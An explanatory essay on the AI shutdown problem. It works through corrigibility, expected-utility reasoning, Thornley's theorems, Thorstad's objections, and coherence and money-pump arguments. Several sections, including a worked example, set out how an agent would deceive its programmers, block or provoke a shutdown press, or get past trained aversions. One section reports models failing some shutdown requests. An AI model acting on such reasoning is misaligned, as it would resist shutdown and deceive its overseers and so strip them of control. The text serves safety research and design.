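# Decision theory and the design of AI agents that people can shut down and correct

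## What is the shutdown problem, and why is it a question for decision theory?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can turn off when they want to and that does its job well the rest of the time. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates it with a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. Russell (2017) argues that, contrary to what some people think, the robot may be unsafe even if nobody gives it human goals such as self-preservation. Death need not be bad in itself for the robot to avoid it, because "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". In a set of lecture slides, Russell concludes that because the robot must fetch the coffee and cannot do so if it is dead, it must disable its off switch.

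The argument applies to tasks other than fetching coffee, since a robot that sorts mail or searches for new drugs also achieves less once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Russell, traces the incentive to avoid shutdown to the robot's objective, not to a built-in instinct.

Most machines don't raise this problem. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem begins with agents that can represent that people might turn them off and can act to prevent it, for instance by copying themselves to another server or talking their operators out of it.

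### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The coffee robot's reasoning belongs to decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. At each timestep, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions, from when the agent starts running to when it shuts down, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For example, the coffee robot might walk to the café, queue, pay, walk back and then shut down. If its owner pressed the switch while it was in the queue, the trajectory would be shorter.

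An agent seldom knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so choosing an action means choosing a lottery. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong.

Preference is defined here by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. In Thornley's example, MuZero has preferences because it acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent and as if rooks are worth more than knights, whether or not it feels anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers instead use the word for a judgment that explains a choice. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine will tamper with its switch doesn't need to settle which usage is right.

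An agent may choose at random between two options because it values them exactly equally or because it has what decision theorists call a preferential gap. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains after some changes that make one option better or worse. The difference matters for some of the proposed designs. Suppose a robot chooses at random between bringing coffee and bringing tea, and then someone adds a biscuit to the coffee. If the robot valued the two drinks exactly equally, it will now always bring the coffee. If it still chooses at random, it has a preferential gap.

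A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that hot coffee on the owner's desk has utility 10 for the robot and no coffee has utility 0. The robot estimates that, if it leaves its switch alone, there is a 10% chance that somebody turns it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected utility of

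0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Disabling the switch takes a few minutes, so the coffee arrives lukewarm, with a utility of 9.5. Because the coffee is certain to arrive, the expected utility is also 9.5, and an agent that maximises expected utility disables the switch. If the delay left the coffee cold, with a utility of 8, the same agent would leave the switch alone. The calculation assigns no value to the robot's survival for its own sake. Several theorems show how far this pattern extends beyond this example.

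### What the axioms show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways of reading such numbers. One can start from the utility function and let it settle what the agent should prefer, or start from the preferences and derive the utility function from them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the second route in the 1940s. They set out four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

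- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. It has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing leaves their ranking unchanged. A robot that prefers espresso to filter coffee also prefers a coin flip between espresso and tea to a coin flip between filter coffee and tea.
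- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it in return for a modest gain.

Continuity implies that people would risk death for ten dollars if the risk were small enough. That sounds odd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would refuse such a gamble still cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

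Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utilities under some utility function. This result is called a representation theorem. The encyclopedia illustrates how preferences yield utilities with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, like that of a thermometer. If Amsterdam were assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same.

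The theorem shows that an observer can describe the agent with a utility function, not that the agent has one stored inside it. Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* makes the same point about people: rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, but may never have heard of it. Similarly, a trained neural network could satisfy the axioms even if no part of it computes an expected utility. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular system obeys the axioms, and whether a capable agent must obey them is a separate dispute. Finally, the utility function can assign value to anything, such as coffee, the comfort of everyone in the building, or the number of paperclips in the world.

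### Why the goal may be wrong

An agent can therefore satisfy every axiom and pursue something that nobody wanted. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues expect such mistakes because the more complex a goal is, the less likely programmers are to specify it perfectly on the first try. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to produce an electronic oscillator. One of the winning circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers, instead of generating its own.

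With ordinary software, such a mistake is easy to correct because the programmers can stop the program, repair it and start it again. Soares and colleagues explain why making a machine more intelligent does not by itself ensure that it will allow this. Suppose an agent that maximises a utility function U learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. If they install U*, the agent will stop pursuing U, which is a bad outcome by the standard of U. So the agent has, by default, a reason to prevent the repair, even though it knows what its programmers intended.

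Thornley argues for a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's goals being right. He grants that an agent that always did what people wanted would need no separate safeguard, since it would shut down whenever they wanted it to. But there is no simple formula for what people want. Engineers build the most capable systems by deep learning, in effect a vast automated process of trial and error, and have little idea what goes on inside the resulting systems. Thornley adds that even when training goes well, an agent faithful to what people want today may be hard to redirect if they change their minds.

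The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something foul it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough about their wishes to stop when they urgently ask. This is a fair point about how likely agents are to resist shutdown, but it is less help to a designer deciding whether to rely on a particular agent. The designer would have to establish that training had left the agent with that much respect for people's requests. If it had not, a safeguard that depended on that respect would fail when it was needed.

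### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction. They list four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
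4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must be corrigible too.

They want an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown, which is a stricter aim than an agent that cannot resist. They compare the problem to a toaster design that is going to burn the bread. Nobody would fix that design by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button have the same flaw, because the agent still gains by finding a method the penalties don't cover.

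Thornley's shutdown problem is narrower. It is the problem of designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition rules out trivial solutions, such as an agent that does nothing. That agent is safe, but Thornley notes that if safe agents are useless, developers may build useful ones that are not safe. The second condition forbids causing the press because, as Soares and colleagues explain, an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button itself might deliberately do harm so that its alarmed programmers press it.

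Thornley calls agents that meet these three conditions "shutdownable". They may still not be corrigible, because the conditions don't forbid lying about other matters or require an agent to repair a broken button or accept a change to its goals. Many authors nevertheless start with this narrower problem. Soares and colleagues do so because it shows the difficulties of corrigibility "in miniature". They don't plan to attach literal buttons to real machines, but shutdown, though a crude form of correction, fits into a small mathematical model with one button and a few timesteps. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) similarly argues that a solution for a single shutdown request is probably key to the general problem of arbitrary instructions and corrections over many steps.

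Even this narrow problem is hard to define precisely. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down would mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If its heavy machinery stops suddenly, people nearby may get hurt. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

Authors also disagree about the ban on causing shutdown. Thorstad drops it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request, and replaces the button with requests of any kind. Carey and Everitt go further with a property they call shutdown instructability. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises this property as three conditions: the agent always shuts down on request, shutting down is never harmful, and the agent ensures that a request arrives whenever staying on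 has negative expected utility. The last condition sometimes requires an agent to bring about a request that Thornley's agent must leave to people. A condition stated only in terms of the button does not distinguish an honest warning from a staged emergency, because both make shutdown more likely.

### Constructive decision theory

Decision theory traditionally has two branches. The descriptive branch studies how people and other agents actually choose, and the normative branch studies how a rational agent ought to choose. Thornley names a third, constructive decision theory, which studies how we want artificial agents to choose and how we can create agents that choose that way.

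A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais illustrates the difference. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Together these choices violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the same 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each. A descriptive theorist records the pattern and tries to explain it. A normative theorist asks whether it is a mistake. A constructive theorist would ask whether a machine that chose this way would be safer or more useful than one that did not, and whether anyone could train it.

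Interest in decision theory as a design tool predates Thornley's name for it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires decision theory, and that two of its standard formulations cannot describe the ideal procedure that a machine should approximate.

Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to have three parts: simple conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that any agent meeting them is shutdownable, and a method of training agents to meet them. Theorems about misbehaviour help in finding such a solution. If every agent that satisfies certain conditions will interfere with its shutdown button, then a safe agent has to violate at least one of them. The designer can ask whether a useful agent could be trained to violate each condition, and whether the violation would help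 keep the agent shutdownable.

Starting from conditions on preferences also widens the range of possible designs. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent behave well around its shutdown button, so they considered only expected utility maximisers. A designer who starts from preferences can drop one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and consider agents that no utility function describes.

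## Why would an agent that maximises expected utility interfere with its off switch?

Soares and colleagues approached this question through agents that a utility function does describe. Their model has a shutdown button and three timesteps:

1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

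The agent uses one utility function if nobody presses the button and another if somebody does. The normal utility function is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function assigns a high number to shutting down and a low number to everything else. Soares and colleagues concede that assuming programmers have such a function is unrealistic, because safe shutdown is hard to define. The agent can misbehave even if they do have one.

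The agent plans backwards by working out which second action it would take after each observation, then choosing the first action with the highest expected utility. After a press, shutting down has the highest utility, so the agent shuts down. But the agent chooses its first action before any press, when it can still affect whether anybody presses the button. It can therefore have a reason to keep people from pressing the button, even if it would always shut down when they did.

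### A worked example

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 if nobody presses the button and 10 if somebody does, and it puts the chance of a press at 0.5. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

The agent could instead mislead its programmers about how the work is going, which would lower the chance of a press to 0.1. The deception takes time away from the task, so it costs 10 if the button stays unpressed. Its expected utility is

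0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82.

The agent deceives its programmers, and it would do so for any loss of utility below 40. A penalty for deception in the normal utility function only adds to that loss. A penalty of 20 on top of the lost time would not change the agent's choice, because the total would still be below 40.

Programmers might respond by making shutdown more attractive. If the outcome is worth 100 whether or not the button is pressed, leaving the button alone yields 100 and the deception yields only 91. But if they make shutdown too attractive, the agent prefers to be shut down. Suppose it can also raise the chance of a press to 0.9, again losing 10 if the button stays unpressed. The table gives the expected utility of each first action for three values of the pressed outcome, with the unpressed outcome always worth 100.

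| Utility if somebody presses the button | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 82 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 96 | 144 |

The agent prevents the press in the top row, leaves the button alone in the middle row and causes the press in the bottom row. Soares and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone if the utility of the pressed case is low enough. The agent likewise prefers a costly action that makes a press more likely if that utility is high enough.

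The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Making a press less likely pays whenever

(fall in the chance of a press) × (unpressed utility − pressed utility)

is greater than

(chance that the button stays unpressed after the interference) × (cost of the interference).

In the top row, the benefit is 0.4 × 90 = 36 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference, 27, is the gap between 82 and 55. When the two cases have equal utility, the benefit is zero and any expected loss is enough to deter the agent. The same holds for causing a press, with the two utilities swapped.

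Soares and colleagues point out that the less utility an agent loses by manipulating the button, the closer to equal its utilities in the pressed and unpressed cases must be. If interfering loses this agent 10 units of utility, it leaves the button alone as long as the pressed case is worth between 77.5 and 102.5. If interfering loses it only 1 unit, the range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. Only exact equality is safe however small the loss. An agent that is better at persuasion or computer security will presumably lose less by interfering, so more capable agents would need a closer match.

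It is also hard to keep the two cases equal. Suppose the programmers set both to 100, and the agent then discovers a better way of doing its job, which raises the unpressed case to 130. Leaving the button alone now yields 115 and the deception yields 118, so the agent again has a reason to deceive them. A technique called utility indifference is meant to restore the balance automatically as the agent's prospects change.

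Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the model's definition of interference includes some harmless actions and misses some forms of manipulation. It covers any action that changes the chance of a press but makes the agent do somewhat worse on its normal goals. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a program it builds will also obey shutdown commands. If this reassures the programmers, it makes a press less likely, but nobody would want to forbid it. The results show that a badly balanced agent will choose some harmful actions, but they don't provide a test for which actions are harmful.

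### When a preference leads to interference

Thornley asks how much of the problem remains when the agent need not maximise expected utility, and proves three theorems.

The First Theorem concerns an agent with three available actions. Leave keeps people in full control of the button, Prevent makes a press less likely and Cause makes a press more likely. The actions affect nothing else, so interference is free. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

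- Option Set Independence: the agent's ranking of two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Transitivity: this is the same condition as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance. A robot that prefers coffee to tea would rather have a 90% chance of coffee than a 50% chance, if it gets tea the rest of the time.
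- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between prospects that the agent values exactly equally makes no difference to it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button. It may still care a great deal about whether anybody presses it.

If an agent that maximises expected utility prefers what it expects to happen with the shutdown button unpressed, it reliably chooses to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it reliably chooses to cause the press.

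In the proof, the agent expects the same future after Prevent, Leave or Cause if the button stays unpressed. Only the record of which action it took differs, and the agent doesn't care about that record. The same is true if somebody presses the button. The three actions are therefore gambles between the same two prospects, with different odds. An agent that prefers the unpressed prospect will prefer Prevent, because Prevent gives the best odds of getting it.

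The theorem shows that an agent with any preference about the button, however weak, will interfere with it if the agent gives up nothing by doing so. This result alone is not very alarming, because an agent might seldom have such a preference, and real interference usually means giving something up. Thornley's other two theorems address these two reasons.

### How rarely an agent lacks a preference

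The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. If an agent that meets these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, completeness implies that it values them exactly equally. It therefore prefers any improved version of X to Y, and Y to any worsened version of X. The same is true with X and Y swapped.

Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its life may be short or long, and in either case it may discover between 0 and 5 facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must prefer that short life to a long life with 3 facts, and must prefer a long life with 5 facts to that short life. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. Of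 the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, it can be indifferent in at most 6, so it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

The proportion of ties falls as the agent distinguishes more levels of achievement. With 100 possible levels instead of 6, there would be 10,000 pairs and at most 100 ties. Thornley admits that the example is too neat, since a useful agent need only usually prefer more facts to fewer. The argument still holds, because any agent with many preferences between lives of the same length will also have many between lives of different lengths.

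Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares the required balance to a knife edge. If the agent ranks a short life and a long life equally, any improvement to the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short life gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

The count of pairs does not show which way the preferences go. An agent could in principle prefer every short life to every long one. The count also does not show how often the agent will face a choice in which its preference matters. But anyone who hopes that a capable agent will have no preference about whether its off switch is pressed has to explain how the agent avoids having one in so many cases.

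### How patience raises the price

Interfering with the button usually takes time, energy or computing power that a fact-finding agent could otherwise use to find facts. The Third Theorem gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough to deter the agent.

Thornley represents each life as a list of utilities, one for each timestep. In the life ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent discovers 6 facts, then 2 more, and then somebody presses the button. The theorem keeps the three assumptions of the Second Theorem and adds Pareto Indifference, the assumption that the agent values two lives equally if they have the same utility at every timestep and somebody presses the button at the same time in both.

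The theorem applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it will accept a loss now for a large enough gain later, and will turn down a gain now to avoid a large enough loss later. An agent that never did either would care only about the next timestep. A timestep lasts only as long as one action, so Thornley expects such an agent would appear to be "flailing wildly".

Now compare a life in which a patient agent carries on working with a life that is identical up to some moment and then ends in shutdown. By completeness, there are three possibilities:

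- The agent prefers to carry on. Because it is patient, there is some early sacrifice, repaid later, that it likes even better than carrying on as before. By transitivity, it prefers making this sacrifice and staying on to shutting down.
- The agent prefers to shut down. Because it is patient, it likes carrying on as before better than some early gain followed by a larger loss. By transitivity, it prefers shutting down to taking that early gain and staying on.
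- The agent values the two lives exactly equally. Both conclusions then follow.

In each case, the agent will give something up early on to influence whether the button is pressed later. Even exact indifference doesn't prevent this, because the sacrifice that a patient agent finds attractive also breaks the indifference.

The fact-finding agent shows how much an agent might give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first. This requires little patience, since the agent gets more than double the facts for waiting one timestep. The agent therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that an idle timestep just before shutdown makes no difference to the agent, so it values ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩ equally. By transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up all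 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutting down at the second. An agent that valued facts equally at both timesteps would give up as many as 100.

These are preferences between whole lives. For them to lead to interference, the effort that would have produced 50 facts must be enough to prevent the shutdown, and the agent must be able to find 101 facts afterwards. Thornley therefore claims only that the theorem "suggests" the agent would be willing to spend resources on interference. How much those resources would protect the agent depends on how well people guard the button.

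One response is to train impatient agents by rewarding early results more than late ones. Thornley calls this promising but notes a trade-off: an impatient agent is worse at any task that needs investment or planning, and every increase in patience makes the agent willing to give up more to interfere with its off switch. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering would require the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

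### Training an aversion to interference

A more direct response is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem would no longer apply.

Thornley doubts that training an agent not to interfere with its off switch could give people much assurance. Suppose trainers give an agent lower reward whenever it blocks a person's path to the button, until it stops doing so. The agent may have learned a general aversion to interference, or it may have learned only to keep out of people's way. A capable agent could interfere in many other ways, such as building a decoy button, getting another agent to do the blocking, or arguing people out of pressing. Trainers could penalise each method as they thought of it, but there is no simple formula for what counts as interference. Thornley also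 argued in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to check which lesson an agent had learned.

An aversion that covered every method could still be too weak. It might hold throughout training, then fail after deployment when the agent saw a chance to achieve its goals on a scale it had never encountered. The Third Theorem is relevant to both worries, because if patient agents will give up a lot to control the button, they may make that sacrifice to search for a method they weren't trained to avoid, or to overcome an aversion.

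None of this shows that training an aversion is useless. Thornley concludes that it can be at most part of a solution.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

None of Thornley's theorems needs all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The First Theorem requires neither completeness nor continuity. It covers an agent that has preferential gaps between many pairs of options, provided that it has a preference about the button in the case at hand. It also covers one that would accept no risk to one goal for any chance of achieving a lesser goal. Both agents will interfere with the button, even though no ordinary utility function describes either of them.

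The Second and Third Theorems require completeness, but not independence or continuity. They therefore apply even to an agent that violates independence by choosing between gambles as people do in Allais's puzzle, though a designer might have hoped such an agent would be easier to control.

The gain in generality is smaller when the theorems are combined, because an agent that meets the conditions of all three satisfies most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with continuity as the clearest exception. The separate lists of conditions still show a designer which condition causes which part of the problem.

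Thornley looks for a condition that a designer could drop. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Perhaps a useful agent could have intransitive preferences, but it is hard to see how these would stop it from interfering with its shutdown button. In the 2024 paper, Thornley finds no condition that is clearly the right one to drop. The two candidates that have received the most work are Option Set Independence, which utility indifference violates, and completeness.

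### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's more familiar assumptions for the sake of argument but objects to the situation it describes. When Thornley's agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause, nobody has asked it to shut down, so the theorem concerns what the agent prefers unconditionally. In an emergency, what matters is what the agent prefers given that somebody has asked it to stop. The two preferences can differ, as in Thorstad's example of a dog that finds something foul but drops it when told to.

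Thorstad adds a step to the model. Before the agent chooses, a person may ask it to shut down. This changes the problem in two ways.

One change is to the agent's beliefs. People seldom make urgent requests for no reason, so a request is evidence that carrying on could be dangerous. Take the agent from the worked example, which expects a utility of 100 with the button unpressed and 10 with it pressed. Suppose the request convinces it that there is a 10% chance that carrying on would lead to a disaster with a utility of −1,000. Carrying on is now worth

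0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10.

The agent now prefers that its shutdown button be pressed. All six of Thornley's assumptions may still hold, but the theorem then implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown. The off-switch game relies on a similar idea, that a person's decision to switch a robot off gives the robot information about its own plans.

The other change is that the agent's possible lives now include the request. An agent that cares about people's wishes might not mind interfering with a button that nobody has mentioned, but mind very much once somebody has asked it to stop, because it would then be disobeying them. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation even if nobody trained it to avoid buttons.

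Thorstad expects defenders of the theorem to reply that future agents may be badly confused about what people want, or may hardly care. He answers that this is a strong assumption that needs its own argument. He points out that his dog does not always obey him, but "he will not eat me". He makes the same complaint about the argument against trained aversions, saying that people need to train a special aversion to interference only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore their requests.

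This criticism succeeds against using the theorems to predict catastrophe. The theorems do not show that any future agent will be indifferent to people's wishes. Current models usually stop when asked, although Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that seven of them failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of explicit requests, depending on the setting.

The objection is weaker against an agent that can act before anybody makes a request. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent always shuts down if its programmers press the button, but it deceives them beforehand so that they never do. An agent that reliably complied with requests could likewise hide whatever would have prompted one. Under Thorstad's own statement of the shutdown problem, agents must not prevent requests, but a preference for complying once asked does not guarantee that they won't. The agent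 would also have to care about people's wishes before they expressed them.

Thornley also has an answer that does not depend on showing that uncaring agents are likely. The 2025 paper treats full alignment as the first line of defence and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown as the second. Both are worth attempting, but both could fail. Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from being rewarded for the right behaviour. The agent might also begin to work against its trainers partway through training. Thornley wants a third line of defence that holds even if the first two fail in these ways.

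The test case is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If somebody asks it to shut down because its factory is about to poison a city, it learns that people object to the factory, but not that the factory will make fewer paperclips. The request gives it no reason to want the shutdown button pressed, except perhaps as a warning that people will try to stop it by other means. It also doesn't mind disobeying, so Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation can still hold after the request. If the agent also meets Thornley's other five assumptions and still expects more paperclips with the button unpressed, it will choose Prevent.

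## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Two of Thornley's theorems apply only to agents with complete preferences, so a designer might escape them by building an agent with preferential gaps. A well-known argument in AI safety implies that a capable agent would not keep its gaps for long:

1. Mathematical theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
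2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not choose dominated strategies.
3. A sufficiently advanced agent will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley traces this reasoning to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made it widely known. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Yudkowsky points out that a person whose preferences between cities run in a circle will "waste a lot of time on taxi rides", and describes this as an instance of "a large family of coherence theorems". Arguments of this type are therefore called coherence arguments.

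### What the theorems show

Thornley looked up the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found that none of them supports the first step.

| Result | What it shows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility | Dominated strategies play no part in them |
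| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

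The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must maximise expected utility, but it assumes completeness, which a designer who wants an agent with preferential gaps is giving up. Completeness had critics long before this debate. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory.

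The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Thornley that English summaries of theorems seldom list every assumption, so it is unfair to say that the theorems do not exist. Shah also proved a small theorem that if an agent will pay to move between possible worlds and nobody can pump money from it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that ruling out cycles falls far short of showing that an agent maximises expected utility. By the end of the exchange, they agreed that the known theorems assume completeness. Anyone who thinks that capable agents must have complete preferences therefore needs a separate argument, usually a money pump.

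### A money pump against a preferential gap

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have had for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. But they prefer the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post and $20 to swap back to the full professorship. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

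An academic who knew what was coming could stop partway. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The academic again starts with the full professorship, and the dean announces three offers, any of which ends the meeting if the academic accepts it:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate post.
3. Take the assistant post.

An academic who refused all three offers would keep the full professorship for free. But they know that they would accept the assistant post if the meeting got that far. Because they prefer the associate post to the assistant post, they would accept the associate post when the dean offered it. At the start, they are effectively choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less $20, and they pay the $20 because they prefer the full professorship even at that price.

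A preferential gap is harder to exploit. Take the robot with a gap between coffee and tea that a biscuit doesn't close. It does prefer coffee with a biscuit to coffee without one. Call the coffee with a biscuit A+, the tea B and the plain coffee A. The robot starts with A+, and a trader makes two offers:

1. The trader offers B for A+. The robot has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. If the robot accepted, the trader offers A for B. The robot has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

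A robot that accepts both offers has swapped coffee with a biscuit for plain coffee, which it likes less, even though it knew about both offers in advance. If it tosses a coin to decide on each offer, it has a 1 in 4 chance of doing this.

Unlike the academic, the robot could have refused either swap without going against its preferences. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up having only exchanged tea for coffee and a biscuit. But a capable agent shouldn't run even a 1 in 4 risk of losing something and getting nothing in return, and it has a simple way to avoid that risk.

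### Keeping to a plan

The robot can decide at the start that if it swaps the coffee and biscuit for tea, it will keep the tea. Resolute choice means making a plan and keeping to it, even where one would otherwise be free to choose differently. If the robot keeps to this plan, it ends up with A+ or B, never A.

Thornley generalises the plan into a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy is immune to every money pump that relies on preferential gaps. Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, as long as it knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive preferences.

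The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that Y is worse than X, so the policy requires Z, but the agent prefers Y to Z. Then Z is also worse than X, by transitivity. But an agent that could see that both remaining options were worse than X would not have turned X down.

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice is irrational. He distinguishes six versions of it, some of which have obvious faults. One requires people to follow a plan even when, all things considered, they would prefer to drop it. Another has them change their preferences to fit the plan, which implies that something was wrong with the original preferences. The version closest to Thornley's policy tells people to follow a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson admits that this version would block his money-pump argument for completeness if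 rationality required people to follow it, but he denies that rationality does. Once the robot is holding the tea, it can no longer have the coffee with a biscuit. Gustafsson thinks that only the remaining options should matter, and the robot has no preference between tea and plain coffee, so the lost option should not rule out the plain coffee.

If Gustafsson is right, an agent with a gap can't count on its own later choices, and he uses this to build a money pump that leaves it no way out. Suppose the robot has coffee with two biscuits. The trader makes up to four offers, and the trading stops as soon as the robot accepts one:

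1. Coffee with one biscuit.
2. Plain coffee.
3. Tea with a biscuit.
4. Plain tea.

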